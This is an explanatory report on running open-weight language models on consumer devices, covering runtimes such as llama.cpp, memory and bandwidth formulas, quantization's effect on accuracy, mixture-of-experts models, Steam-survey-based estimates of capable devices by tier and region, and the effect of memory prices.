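# Running capable language models on consumer devices: the spread, persistence and governance of AI capability

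## How a language model runs on a personal device

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Most people use one over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, and the user's phone or laptop only sends the question and displays the answer. But a model is a file of numbers, and some developers publish the file. Anyone with a powerful enough gaming PC, laptop or phone can download it and run the model on the device without going through a company, which is called local running. Most models run this way contain between a few billion and a few tens of billions of numbers, far fewer than the largest models in data centres.

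Local running matters to AI governance because most of a developer's control over a model depends on the model staying on the developer's own machines. While it is there, the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's disk. How far local running can spread depends heavily on hardware, and two short formulas, one for memory and one for speed, explain most of what a given device can do.

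### What people download, and what runs it

The numbers in the file are the model's parameters, also called weights. Training sets them, and they hold everything the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or licensed hosts.

The file needs a program, usually called a runtime, that loads the weights and splits the user's text into tokens (the units a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word). The runtime then calculates the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats these two steps. Using a finished model this way is called inference, as opposed to training.

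The hobby began with llama.cpp, a runtime that the programmer Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. Its original goal was to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, and the code "was hacked in an evening", according to the original notes quoted by Willison (2026) in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. Willison had a 7-billion-parameter model working on a laptop that night and a 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. The llama.cpp documentation now lists support for Apple chips, ordinary PC processors and graphics cards from several makers. If a model is too large for the graphics card, llama.cpp can split it between the card and the main processor. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes its file format, GGUF, which stores the weights with a description of the model so that the operating system can map the file directly into memory.

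Few users need to handle any of this directly. *Hosting free open AI models on a MacBook Pro* (2026) recommends Ollama to people who like a command line and LM Studio to people who want a graphical interface. LM Studio can hide models that are too big for the machine. Ollama connects to about a dozen coding tools, so people can use a local model through the same interface as a paid one.

When the same person sends a request to a provider instead, the prompt travels to a data centre, the provider runs it through weights that the user never sees, and the answer comes back. The provider can log or filter the conversation, refuse the request, or swap in a different model without telling the user. When the model runs locally, none of this happens unless the user sets it up, but the user has to buy the hardware and electricity. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025)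 found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running identical models.

### Open weights and on-device models are different things

"Open-weight" and "on-device" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. They overlap in one case, where a user downloads published weights and runs them on a device they control. Two other cases look similar but differ in who holds the power.

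A cloud company can download the same published weights and rent out access to them. *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026) reports that roughly a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, go to open-weight models. A company that hosts an open model still sees the customer's prompts and can close the account, but another host can offer the identical weights, which is an advantage over using a closed model. Ollama and LM Studio now offer cloud-hosted models alongside local ones in the same program, which makes the distinction between local and hosted use even less clear.

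A phone maker can also build its own model into the operating system, as with Apple Intelligence and Google's Gemini Nano. The model runs on the phone, but the maker can update or delete it, and Apple doesn't publish its model's weights. These models have also been small. Edge0 (2026), a developer of local models, puts Apple's at about 3 billion parameters and the versions of Gemini Nano at 1.8 and 3.25 billion. Apple (2024) describes sending harder requests to larger models on its own servers, a system it calls Private Cloud Compute. A built-in model may be nearly as good as local running for a user who cares only about privacy, but anyone who wants a model that no company can take back needs a copy of the file containing its weights.

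### How much memory a model needs

To run at a normal speed, the whole set of weights has to sit in fast memory. On a gaming PC this usually means the graphics card's own memory, called VRAM. Apple's computers have a single pool, called unified memory, which the main and graphics processors share. The space that the weights take up is

**bytes of weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers typically publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB of memory, which is too much for many personal devices, and one with 32 billion takes up 64 GB, which is too much for nearly all of them.

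Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. The simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, as Kurt describes it, divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one scale, *s*, for each block and a whole number, *q*, between −8 and 7 for each weight. The runtime recovers each weight approximately as *s × q*. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3 and comes back as 0.03. The scale takes 16 bits, which adds half a bit per weight, so the "4-bit" format uses about 4.5 bits per weight. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the expected squared rounding error, which is why the model's quality falls slightly at first and then quickly.

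At 4.5 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 4.5 GB, and the 32-billion-parameter model needs 18 GB. Real files are often slightly bigger because the software keeps a few sensitive parts at higher precision. In Kurt's tests, one popular 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B was 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.9 GB.

The weights are only part of the bill. To produce each new token, the model has to look back at all the earlier ones, and the runtime avoids repeating old work by keeping two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in every layer of the model. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for 16-bit values as

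**2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes**

where the first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in 16 bits. (A head is one of the parallel channels through which a layer looks back at the text.) Take a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. Each token costs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. That sounds like nothing. But 32,000 tokens, around 24,000 words, come to 8.4 GB, and the total rises from 18 GB to more than 26 GB. A 24 GB graphics card that loads the model comfortably will run out of room partway through a long document.

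The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. By Patel and Singh's figures, the older Llama-2 7B would need 68.7 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama-3 8B would need 17.2 GB because groups of its attention heads share keys and values. Some newer designs compress the cache roughly tenfold compared with the oldest approach.

How much of this fits on a real device also depends on what else the device is doing. Alderson, in a sceptical essay on local AI, would reserve at least 4 GB of a phone's memory and 8 GB of a laptop's for the operating system and apps. That leaves about 4 GB on an 8 GB phone and 8 GB on a 16 GB laptop, so the 8-billion model at 4.5 GB fits on the laptop and just misses the phone. Alderson goes further and argues that useful agents, which read emails and call other software, need a 7-billion model and 32,000 tokens of text, and that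 this comes close to 16 GB. That looks too gloomy for current designs. Llama-3 8B needs about 4.2 GB of cache at that length, which together with the quantized weights makes 9 GB or so. Still, 9 GB is more than the same laptop has to spare, so the practical complaint survives. (How many devices clear each of these bars is the subject of the next section.)

### What quantization costs in accuracy

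These calculations assume that a model reduced to 4 bits per weight behaves much like the original. Recent measurements mostly support this assumption, with some exceptions.

Kurt ran 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B through five standard tests covering school mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The 16-bit original averaged 69.47, and a standard 4-bit version averaged 69.15, a negligible difference. The smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.49, with the largest drop in mathematics, from 77.6 to 68.3. Another 3-bit version, only slightly larger, averaged 68.78, so the details of the format matter at least as much as the nominal number of bits.

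Those tests are fairly easy by current standards, but results on harder tasks are similar. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) had models carry out data tasks with tools. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version fit in about 6.5 GB and beat a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared models of several sizes at 16 bits with their smallest conventional 4- or 8-bit versions, which reduced weight memory by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6. When the models had 50 attempts at each problem and a checker to verify the answers, accuracy differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between the two versions.

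The loss of accuracy from quantization shows up in long reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. At full precision, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.5 across six reasoning tests. Four careful methods of quantizing it to 4 bits gave averages between 70.7 and 73.2, but simply rounding each weight to the nearest available value gave 61.2. At 3 bits, the same model averaged between 45.7 and 67.1, depending on the method. A 30-billion-parameter model's score hardly fell at 4 bits, even with plain rounding. The tests had at most 100 questions each, so differences of a point or two mean little.

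More surprisingly, Lian and colleagues found that quantized models often take more tokens to reach the right answer because they repeat steps and checks. For the 4-billion model, the careful 4-bit methods made the reasoning about 5 to 12% longer, and two of the 3-bit methods nearly quadrupled its length. The extra tokens reduce the time that quantization saves. On one set of problems, the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the full-precision model took 285, even though the 4-bit model could generate each token faster.

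Going down to 2 bits per parameter would let small devices hold much larger models, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *ThinkBit* (2026), an off-the-shelf 2-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.2 on a mathematics test, and extra training at low precision raised the score to 92.2. On harder competition problems, the retrained 8-billion model scored 46.9, against 71.2 at full precision, and the 14-billion model scored 57.7, against 73.6. With about 4 GB available, a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits would therefore probably do better than one with 14 billion at 2 bits. That may change as training methods improve, but for now 4 bits is the sensible default, and most figures in discussions of local AI are based on it.

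### How fast it runs

When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and every weight takes part in calculating every token. The chip can't keep 18 GB of weights next to its arithmetic units, so it has to fetch all of them from memory again for each token. The arithmetic is quick and the fetching is slow. This gives a ceiling:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights**

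Bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second. "Active" weights are the ones that a token actually uses, which in an ordinary ("dense") model means all of them. Apple gives a bandwidth of 120 GB/s for its basic M4 laptop chip and up to 546 GB/s for the M4 Max. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has a 512-bit connection to its memory running at 28 gigabits per second on each line, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*, and 512 × 28 ÷ 8 makes 1,792 GB/s. The KV cache has to come through the same pipe, so a long text lowers the ceiling. For the 32-billion model at 4.5 bits:

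| Device | Bandwidth | Ceiling with a short text (18 GB per token) | Ceiling after 32,000 tokens (26.4 GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Apple M4 | 120 GB/s | about 7 tokens/s | about 4.5 tokens/s |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 GB/s | about 30 tokens/s | about 21 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | about 100 tokens/s | about 68 tokens/s |

Seven tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, so the cheap laptop is fast enough for chat but too slow for long reasoning. In tests by Lian and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter model at full precision wrote an average of more than 18,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem. An answer of that length takes about three quarters of an hour at 7 tokens a second and three minutes at 100. The laptop can run the same model as the gaming PC and eventually produce an answer of the same quality, but the wait makes it impractical for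 many uses.

Real machines run below the ceiling. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) measured three runtimes on an RTX 5090 at 73 to 75% of it, which would reduce the 100 in the table to about 74. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) studied four data-centre cards and attributed the shortfall on the fastest to the time the main processor spends issuing each small piece of work. Better software can recover some of that lost speed. *GreenBench* (2026) tested five small models on an Apple M4 Pro and found that speed fell almost in proportion to model size, as the rule predicts. It also found that answers of around 200 tokens were markedly slower per token than answers of around 15, and attributed this to the growing KV cache. By the formula above, the cache for 200 tokens takes up only some tens of megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for the weights, so most of that slowdown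 probably has another cause.

Unlike writing the answer, reading the prompt is limited by computing power, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together in one pass through the weights. On an Apple M5 Pro, Waschkowski and colleagues measured a dense 27-billion-parameter model reading about 500 tokens per second and writing about 18. At that rate, a 16,000-token prompt delays the start of the answer by about half a minute. Alderson emphasizes this delay and, counting the time spent on the prompt, puts a desktop graphics card running an 8-billion-parameter model at under 10 tokens per second with 16,000 tokens of context, compared with 100 with a short context. To reduce the delay, Apple's newest chips add matrix units that make reading several times faster but do not speed up writing.

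Speculative decoding is a common way around the limit on writing speed. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. The second model takes up additional memory.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The speed rule counts only the active weights, which favors a popular family called mixture-of-experts models. These models divide most of their weights into many small blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts in every layer and skips the rest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model used in many of these tests, has 35 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion for any one token. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8 per token.

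Three billion weights at 4.5 bits each come to 1.7 GB to read per token. This gives the basic M4 laptop a ceiling of about 70 tokens a second with this model, compared with 8 for a dense 27-billion model. Measurements also show a speedup, though a smaller one. On their M5 Pro, Waschkowski and colleagues got between 63 and 111 tokens per second from the 35-billion mixture, depending on the runtime, and 15 to 18 from the dense 27-billion model. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) found that the speed of a dense 70-billion model on Apple computers rose in line with memory bandwidth, while the speed of a mixture-of-experts model depended more on how new the chip was, which suggests that something other than bandwidth was limiting it.

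Activating only a few experts per token doesn't save memory. The router selects experts during the calculation and may select any of the 256 in a layer, so all of them have to be loaded. The 35-billion-parameter model takes 19.5 GB at 4 bits, a little more than a dense 32-billion model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise distinguish active parameters, which determine speed and power, from total parameters, which determine storage. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B activates only a small part of itself for each token, yet needs something like an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. Mixture-of-experts designs therefore help most on machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as a well-equipped Mac, and less on gaming cards, which have less memory but faster.

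### Running a model that doesn't fit

If a token needs only a few experts, the rest could be kept somewhere cheaper, such as the computer's ordinary memory, and moved onto the graphics card when the router selects them. *MoE-CORE* (2026) is a system of this kind. Its main difficulty is that the transfer can start only after the router has chosen, so the processor is idle until the experts arrive.

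The other option is the solid-state drive, which is much larger than memory but much slower. The drives in *Hosting free open AI models on a MacBook Pro* read about 5 GB per second, while the laptop's memory delivers 273 GB per second. Reading a dense 18 GB model from such a drive would take more than three and a half seconds per token, so the drive is nearly useless for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 GB of active weights would take a third of a second per token in the worst case, and less when the experts it needs are still in memory from earlier tokens. *FlashMoE* (2026) uses a small learned predictor to decide which experts to keep in memory, and runs up to 2.6 times faster than earlier systems.

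*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by the developers of the Edge0 runtime, gives the most detailed account. They left the experts of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the drive and trained a set of small predictors to guess, one token ahead, which experts each layer would need. The drive can then fetch those experts while the chip processes the current token. When a guess is wrong, the model uses the guessed experts anyway, and a further round of training adapts it to the substitution. The developers also cut the number of experts used per layer from eight to four.

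On a 24 GB Mac mini, an ordinary runtime that held all the weights in memory generated 3.9 tokens per second, because so little memory was left that the system kept moving data to and from the drive. Edge0 reached 20.4 tokens per second while holding 2.9 GiB in memory. It reached 19.9 without its predictors, so nearly all of the gain on that machine came from streaming the weights and using fewer experts. The predictors helped more on a 16 GB MacBook, where the weights did not fit in memory, raising the speed from 3.5 to 6.4 tokens per second. The average score over five tests dropped from 83.2 to 79.2, and the score in competition mathematics dropped from 92.7 to 86.6.

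The 2.9 GiB figure counts only the memory that the runtime must hold and can't give back. The operating system also keeps recently read experts in free memory, which other programs can reclaim when they need it. With that memory included, the process peaked at 5.6 GiB on the 16 GB laptop. Keeping those experts in memory makes the model faster, so a machine with only 3 GiB free would run it more slowly than these figures suggest.

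The same caution applies more strongly to the boldest claim so far. In November 2026 Edge0 released Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active. From internal testing, the developer reported a peak of 29 GB of memory and over 80 tokens per second on a laptop. By the memory rule, 145 billion parameters at 4.5 bits would take 82 GB, and the announcement describes a similar total, with a library of experts of about 40 GB in system memory and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on the drive. The speed is believable on a fast laptop, since 10 billion active weights at 4.5 bits need about 450 GB/s of memory bandwidth for 80 tokens a second, and Edge0 also uses speculative decoding. The memory figure is harder to explain. A MacBook Pro, one of Edge0's examples of a suitable machine, has a single shared pool of memory, and a 40 GB library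 doesn't fit inside a 29 GB peak. The 29 GB probably leaves out memory that the system could reclaim, in which case the laptop that reaches 80 tokens a second has much more than 32 GB installed.

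## How many personal devices can run one

There is no official count of the devices that can run a language model. Apple publishes a single total for all Apple devices in use. Valve, which owns the PC game store Steam, publishes the share of gaming machines with each size of memory, but not the number of machines. Any estimate has to multiply a few published figures by a few guesses, and the result depends heavily on the guesses.

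The number depends mostly on the size of the model. Around two billion devices, about three quarters of them phones, probably have enough memory for a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters. About 17 million can hold a dense 32-billion-parameter model entirely in fast memory, and about 3 million can hold a 100-billion-parameter model.

### Four tiers of memory

The estimate groups devices into tiers by how much memory is left for the model. Using Alderson's figures, it reserves 4 GB on a phone and 8 GB on a laptop for everything else, while a graphics card can use nearly all its VRAM for the model. A laptop with 16 GB of memory and a gaming PC with an 8 GB card are therefore in the same tier, though the gaming PC is several times faster.

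| Usable memory | Model size | Weights at 4.5 bits each | Typical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 GB | 3–8 billion | 1.7–4.5 GB | Phone with 8 or 12 GB, laptop with 16 GB, 8 GB graphics card |
| 12–16 GB | 14–20 billion | 7.9–11.3 GB | 12 or 16 GB graphics card, Mac with 24 GB |
| 24–32 GB | 30–40 billion | 16.9–22.5 GB | 24 or 32 GB graphics card, Mac with 32 to 48 GB |
| 56 GB or more | about 100 billion, mixture-of-experts | about 56 GB | Mac or recent Windows PC with 64 to 128 GB of unified memory |

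These limits are approximate. An 8 GB phone easily fits a 3-billion-parameter model, but it can barely fit a 7-billion one with a short text. A 64 GB Mac could load the weights of a 100-billion model but would have no memory left for the KV cache, so its practical limit is somewhat lower. A machine with 128 GB has room for both. Until recently nearly all such machines were Macs, but NVIDIA (2026) has announced Windows PCs built around a chip called RTX Spark, with up to 128 GB of unified memory, and advertises them as able to run 120-billion-parameter models. Many buyers will choose a cheaper version with less memory.

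### The Steam survey and its errors

The best public data on gaming PCs comes from Valve, which asks a sample of Steam users each month for permission to record their hardware. In November 2026, 35.01% of the surveyed systems had 8 GB of VRAM, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and 2.32% had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The remaining quarter had less than 8 GB or a less common size.

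Four months earlier, in July, 25.90% of systems had 16 GB and 25.32% had 8 GB, according to the hardware site HotHardware, and Valve's figure for 24 GB was 5.43%. The fall in the 16 GB share between July and November obviously doesn't reflect a real change in people's hardware. If there are about 200 million machines on Steam, nearly 18 million of them would have had to lose their graphics card, or half its memory, in that time.

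Sampling noise can't explain the change either. In a random sample of only 10,000 machines, the estimate of a 20% share would be within about 0.8 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, but the 16 GB share moved by almost 9 points. So either Valve sampled a different mix of people or its software read the memory differently.

There is evidence that the mix of people in Steam's hardware survey changes from month to month. The share of a single graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5070, is a good test of this because the software is unlikely to mistake one model for another. Murtaza (2026), in *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*, puts the card in 5.86% of systems in September. Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, puts it at 3.78% in October, level with the five-year-old RTX 3060, and at 3.68% in November. For the October drop to reflect a real change in ownership,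 about 4 million cards would have had to go out of use in a month. Schroth connects the card's earlier lead with users who run Steam in Simplified Chinese. If the number of Chinese machines in the sample varies from month to month, the share of every card popular in China varies with it.

Steam's hardware detection has also gone wrong before. In February 2026 Valve said it had fixed a bug in how Steam reported VRAM, but it did not say how far off the earlier figures had been (Saha, 2026, *Steam addresses issue misrepresenting VRAM data in hardware surveys*). Since the fix, Steam reports only the card with the most memory when a PC has several, so the survey misses a few enthusiasts who spread one model across two cards. The November jump looks like another detection problem. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks a sampling error or a change in detection is more likely than a real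 shift, and GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* suggests that Valve changed how it sorts cards into memory sizes.

HotHardware had already doubted the July figure. If a quarter of gamers had 16 GB cards, some of those cards should have been near the top of the list of models, but the two most common were the RTX 3060, with 12 GB, and the laptop version of the RTX 4060, with 8 GB. The highest-ranked card that comes with 16 GB was the RTX 5060 Ti at 2.4%, and Nvidia also sells an 8 GB version. HotHardware guessed that Steam was including integrated graphics, which borrow the computer's system memory because they have none of their own, and in some cases counting system memory as VRAM.

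This is only partly an error for local running, because a PC whose graphics chip can borrow 16 GB of memory can hold a 20-billion-parameter model. It would read the weights at the speed of ordinary memory, several times slower than a gaming card. The November shares are probably more accurate for graphics cards, so the middle estimate uses them, and the high estimate uses July's 24 GB figure.

### How many machines the percentages describe

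Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, estimates that Steam has roughly 200 million monthly users, up from the 132 million Valve last officially reported in 2021. The first of two estimates uses the number of EU users, which Valve must publish under EU law and which averaged 31.1 million a month in the second half of 2025. Valve's map of download traffic shows that Europe accounts for 19.2% of the total, or 15.7% without the UK, Norway and other non-EU countries. Dividing 31.1 million by 0.157 gives 198 million users worldwide. The second estimate uses the number of people on Steam at the same moment, which rose from about 25 million in 2021 to about 40 million in late 2025. If monthly users grew in proportion, there are now about 210 million.

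Both methods have weaknesses. GamesRadar+'s *Steam is more than 50% larger than PlayStation according to expert's estimate* points out that nobody outside Valve knows how much activity makes a user "active", and that traffic doesn't exactly match the number of people. Still, the two estimates agree to within 6%, which is reassuring. Using Valve's own peak of 42 million simultaneous users, reported in PC Gamer's *Valve says Steam users downloaded 100 exabytes of games in 2025*, would raise the second estimate to 222 million.

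The number of machines can be higher or lower than the number of users. Valve told developers in 2026 that more than half of active users had played on more than one device in the previous year, according to GameDev Reports' *Valve*. If every second user had one extra machine, there would be 300 million machines. Other users share a family computer or play in an internet café, which lowers the count. A reasonable central estimate is 200 million machines, with a range of 160 million to 300 million.

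Nvidia makes 72.3% of the graphics processors in the November survey, according to Judd's figures, so the middle estimate implies about 145 million GeForce machines. That number is plausible given Nvidia's sales. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion* covers the company's best year for gaming so far. If Nvidia earns around $400 per chip (a guess), that revenue represents 40 million chips. At that rate, selling 145 million would take between three and four years, about as long as many gamers keep a card.

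Macs need a separate estimate because they make up only 2.2% of the machines on Steam. Apple (2026) counts more than 2.5 billion active devices but doesn't break them down by product or memory. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026) gives Mac revenue of $8.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025. If the average price was $1,300, Apple sold about 6.5 million Macs that quarter, or roughly 25 million a year. At that rate, it has sold about 150 million Macs with its own chips over the six years it has offered them. If a fifth of those are no longer used, 120 million are still in use.

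Phones are the largest group and the one with the weakest data. Perhaps 4.5 billion smartphones are in use, along with about 1.4 billion Windows PCs, of which 1.2 billion are not on Steam. Any figure for the share with enough memory is a guess. At least 8 GB is now normal on expensive phones and common on mid-priced ones, but people keep phones for years, and billions of cheap ones have 4 or 6 GB. Expensive phones do get replaced quickly. MacRumors reports iPhone revenue of $85.3 billion for the same quarter, which implies sales of about 85 million iPhones at around $1,000 each, nearly all of them with 8 GB or more.

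### The estimate

These are the assumptions. The shares for Macs, phones and other PCs are judgements. Their low and high estimates are far apart because there is little evidence to base them on.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on Steam | 160 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| – with 8 GB of VRAM | 25.3% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| – with 12 or 16 GB | 29.3% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
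| – with 24 GB | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 120 million Macs: with 16 GB | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| – with 24 GB | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| – with 32 to 48 GB | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| – with 64 GB or more | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 4.5 billion smartphones: with 8 GB or more | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 1.2 billion other Windows PCs: with 16 GB or more | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Windows PCs with 64 GB or more of unified memory | almost none | 0.5 million | 2 million |

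The low case for 12 or 16 GB cards treats half of November's 16 GB readings as mistakes. Multiplying through gives the following.

| Usable memory | Model size | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 GB | 3–8 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.1 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 12–16 GB | 14–20 billion | 52 million | 85 million | 128 million |
| 24–32 GB | 30–40 billion | 9 million | 14 million | 31 million |
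| 56 GB or more | about 100 billion | 1 million | 3 million | 7 million |

For example, the middle figure for 24–32 GB is 4.6 million Steam machines (2.32% of 200 million) plus 9.6 million Macs (8% of 120 million). Each device appears only in the highest tier it reaches, so the number that can run a 14-billion-parameter model is the sum of the last three rows, about 100 million.

The table's most robust finding is that the number of devices drops sharply after the first row, 4–8 GB. The low estimate for that tier is more than seven times the combined high estimates for all the larger tiers. Phones and ordinary laptops have at most about 8 GB of usable memory, and devices with more are ones their owners bought for games, video editing or AI.

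ABI Research's *Installed Base for On-Device AI* (2025) offers a loose check on the top row. It forecasts 5.47 billion devices with a dedicated AI chip by 2030, after growth of 13% a year from 2023. Working backwards at that rate gives about 3.4 billion in 2026. If the mix of devices stays constant, more than half of those are personal and work devices, so at least 1.7 billion. That is roughly in line with the table's 2.1 billion, but ABI Research counts devices with AI chips regardless of memory. Its count would include a phone with an AI chip and 4 GB of memory, which the table excludes, and miss a five-year-old gaming PC that the table includes.

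The table counts the roughly 4 million Macs on Steam twice, which makes little difference. The high case assumes that people's second gaming machines are as good as their first, but many are probably old laptops or handhelds. The table also counts devices rather than people, so somebody with a recent phone, a work laptop and a gaming PC appears three times. The number of people who own at least one device in the top row is therefore well below 2.1 billion, and probably closer to 1.6 billion, the number of phones.

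The figures would be higher if the table included tablets, office workstations with large graphics cards, and the few phones with 16 GB or more of memory. The most serious omission is Steam machines with a small graphics card and plenty of ordinary memory.

### The same PCs with a mixture-of-experts model

Graphics cards with 24 GB of memory are rare, but system memory is much more plentiful. According to HardverFokusz.hu, 37.38% of Steam systems had 32 GB of system memory in November, which is about 75 million machines. Allowing 8 GB for Windows and game launchers leaves 24 GB, enough for the 4-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which takes 19.5 GB.

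The main limitation is usually speed. A typical desktop with two channels of older DDR4 memory can deliver 51 GB per second, so a dense 32-billion-parameter model that reads 18 GB per token would generate under 3 tokens per second. The Qwen mixture-of-experts model reads only 1.7 GB per token, which raises the maximum to 30 tokens per second. Real speeds would be lower, perhaps by half, and the main processor would be slow to process long prompts. Moving part of the model to the graphics card, as llama.cpp allows, speeds up both generation and prompt processing.

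About 17 million devices can run a model of 30 to 40 billion parameters if the model is dense or the user needs full speed. If a mixture-of-experts model running at reading speed or a little faster is enough, the figure is roughly 90 million, and higher still if the office PCs with 32 GB of memory are included. Most of the additional machines are gaming PCs that the table already counts, but one or two rows lower because of their graphics cards.

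Streaming experts from the drive, as Lin and colleagues do, would lower the hardware requirement further, to a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Hardware estimates like these go out of date as people buy better machines and as developers fit larger models into the machines people already have. Over the past year, fitting larger models into existing machines has probably had the larger effect.

### Which countries have them

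Carless's traffic method also gives rough numbers of Steam users for the two largest markets, 48 million in China and 39.5 million in the United States. Together with the EU's 31.1 million, they make up 60% of the world total. Users are spread unevenly relative to population.

| Region | Steam users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.5 million | about 12% |
| European Union | 31.1 million | about 7% |
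| China | 48 million | about 3.4% |
| Everywhere else | about 79 million | about 1.3% |

"Everywhere else" covers about 6 billion people and includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada, so the share in most poor countries must be well under 1%. Carless warns that differences in broadband speed distort the method. People with fast connections probably download more per head, which would make the figures for poorer countries somewhat too low. But a gamer in a poor country is also less likely to have a large graphics card, and Valve's shares are worldwide, so they don't reflect that difference. For machines with 12 GB or more, the gap between countries is probably wider than the table shows.

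Price is the obvious reason. In April 2026, TweakTown listed one version of the RTX 4090, a 24 GB card from 2022, at about $3,390, which is more than India's annual GDP per person. The 12 GB RTX 5070 has a list price of $550, but Murtaza notes that shops charged far more in autumn 2026.

Phones are far more evenly spread. A mid-priced Android phone with 8 GB costs a fraction of a gaming PC, and its owner has already bought it for other reasons. In much of Africa and South Asia the phone is the only device in the house that could run a model at all, which means that people there are mostly limited to models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters. (Whether a model of that size is worth having is a separate question, which depends on how capable it is.)

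### The memory shortage

Rising memory prices mean that the larger tiers may no longer fill up as people replace their devices. Until 2025, each generation of devices had more memory than the last at about the same price. AI data centres now need enormous amounts of memory, and chip makers have been serving them first. Memory chip prices rose by 40 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to GamesBeat's *The wondrous big numbers of Apple’s earnings*. TweakTown expects fewer GeForce cards on the market because the AI industry is competing for both the memory and the graphics chips. Judd adds that Nvidia appears to have cancelled the "Super" versions of its current cards, which were rumoured to have more memory, and may delay the next generation.

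The companies that rent out AI over the internet are buying so much memory that they are making it more expensive for people to run AI on their own devices, though this doesn't seem to be deliberate.

The Steam survey probably can't show yet how much difference the shortage has made, though some commentators have looked for the answer there. In September 2026, 32 GB of system memory became more common than 16 GB for the first time, despite the price surge, according to TechSpot's *Steam's latest survey shows 32GB RAM overtaking 16GB* (2026). A month later the 32 GB share fell by more than 5%, and Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* asked whether the shortage was now reaching ordinary gamers. By November, 16 GB was ahead again, at 41.39%.

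But expensive memory affects only the computers people buy next, not the ones they already own. If gamers replace a fifth of their machines each year, and the shortage cuts the share of new machines with 32 GB from a half to a third, the share of all machines with 32 GB would be about 0.3 points lower than otherwise after one month and about 3 points lower after a year. The October fall was far too large and sudden for that, and it followed an equally sudden rise, so a change in the sample explains it better.

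Tom's Hardware's claim about new machines is better supported. Shops have been offering PCs with less memory and storage for months, and if this continues, the effect on the installed base will build up slowly. The 24–32 GB tier and the one above it will most likely grow more slowly in 2027 than they would have otherwise, and mainly among people who can pay the higher prices. The lowest tier should be less affected, because so many existing phones have less than 8 GB that ordinary replacement keeps adding devices to it. Reversing that growth would take a more drastic change, such as phone makers going back to 6 GB in their mid-priced models.

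Existing devices remain as capable as they were. A 2023 gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card will be able to run the 30-billion-parameter models released next year, and current prices give its owner a good reason to keep it.

### Devices that could and devices that do

Almost none of these two billion devices have run a language model that their owners downloaded. The number that have is much harder to estimate than the number that could, because running a model locally leaves little trace. llama.cpp needs no account and works without an internet connection, and other programs include it under their own names.

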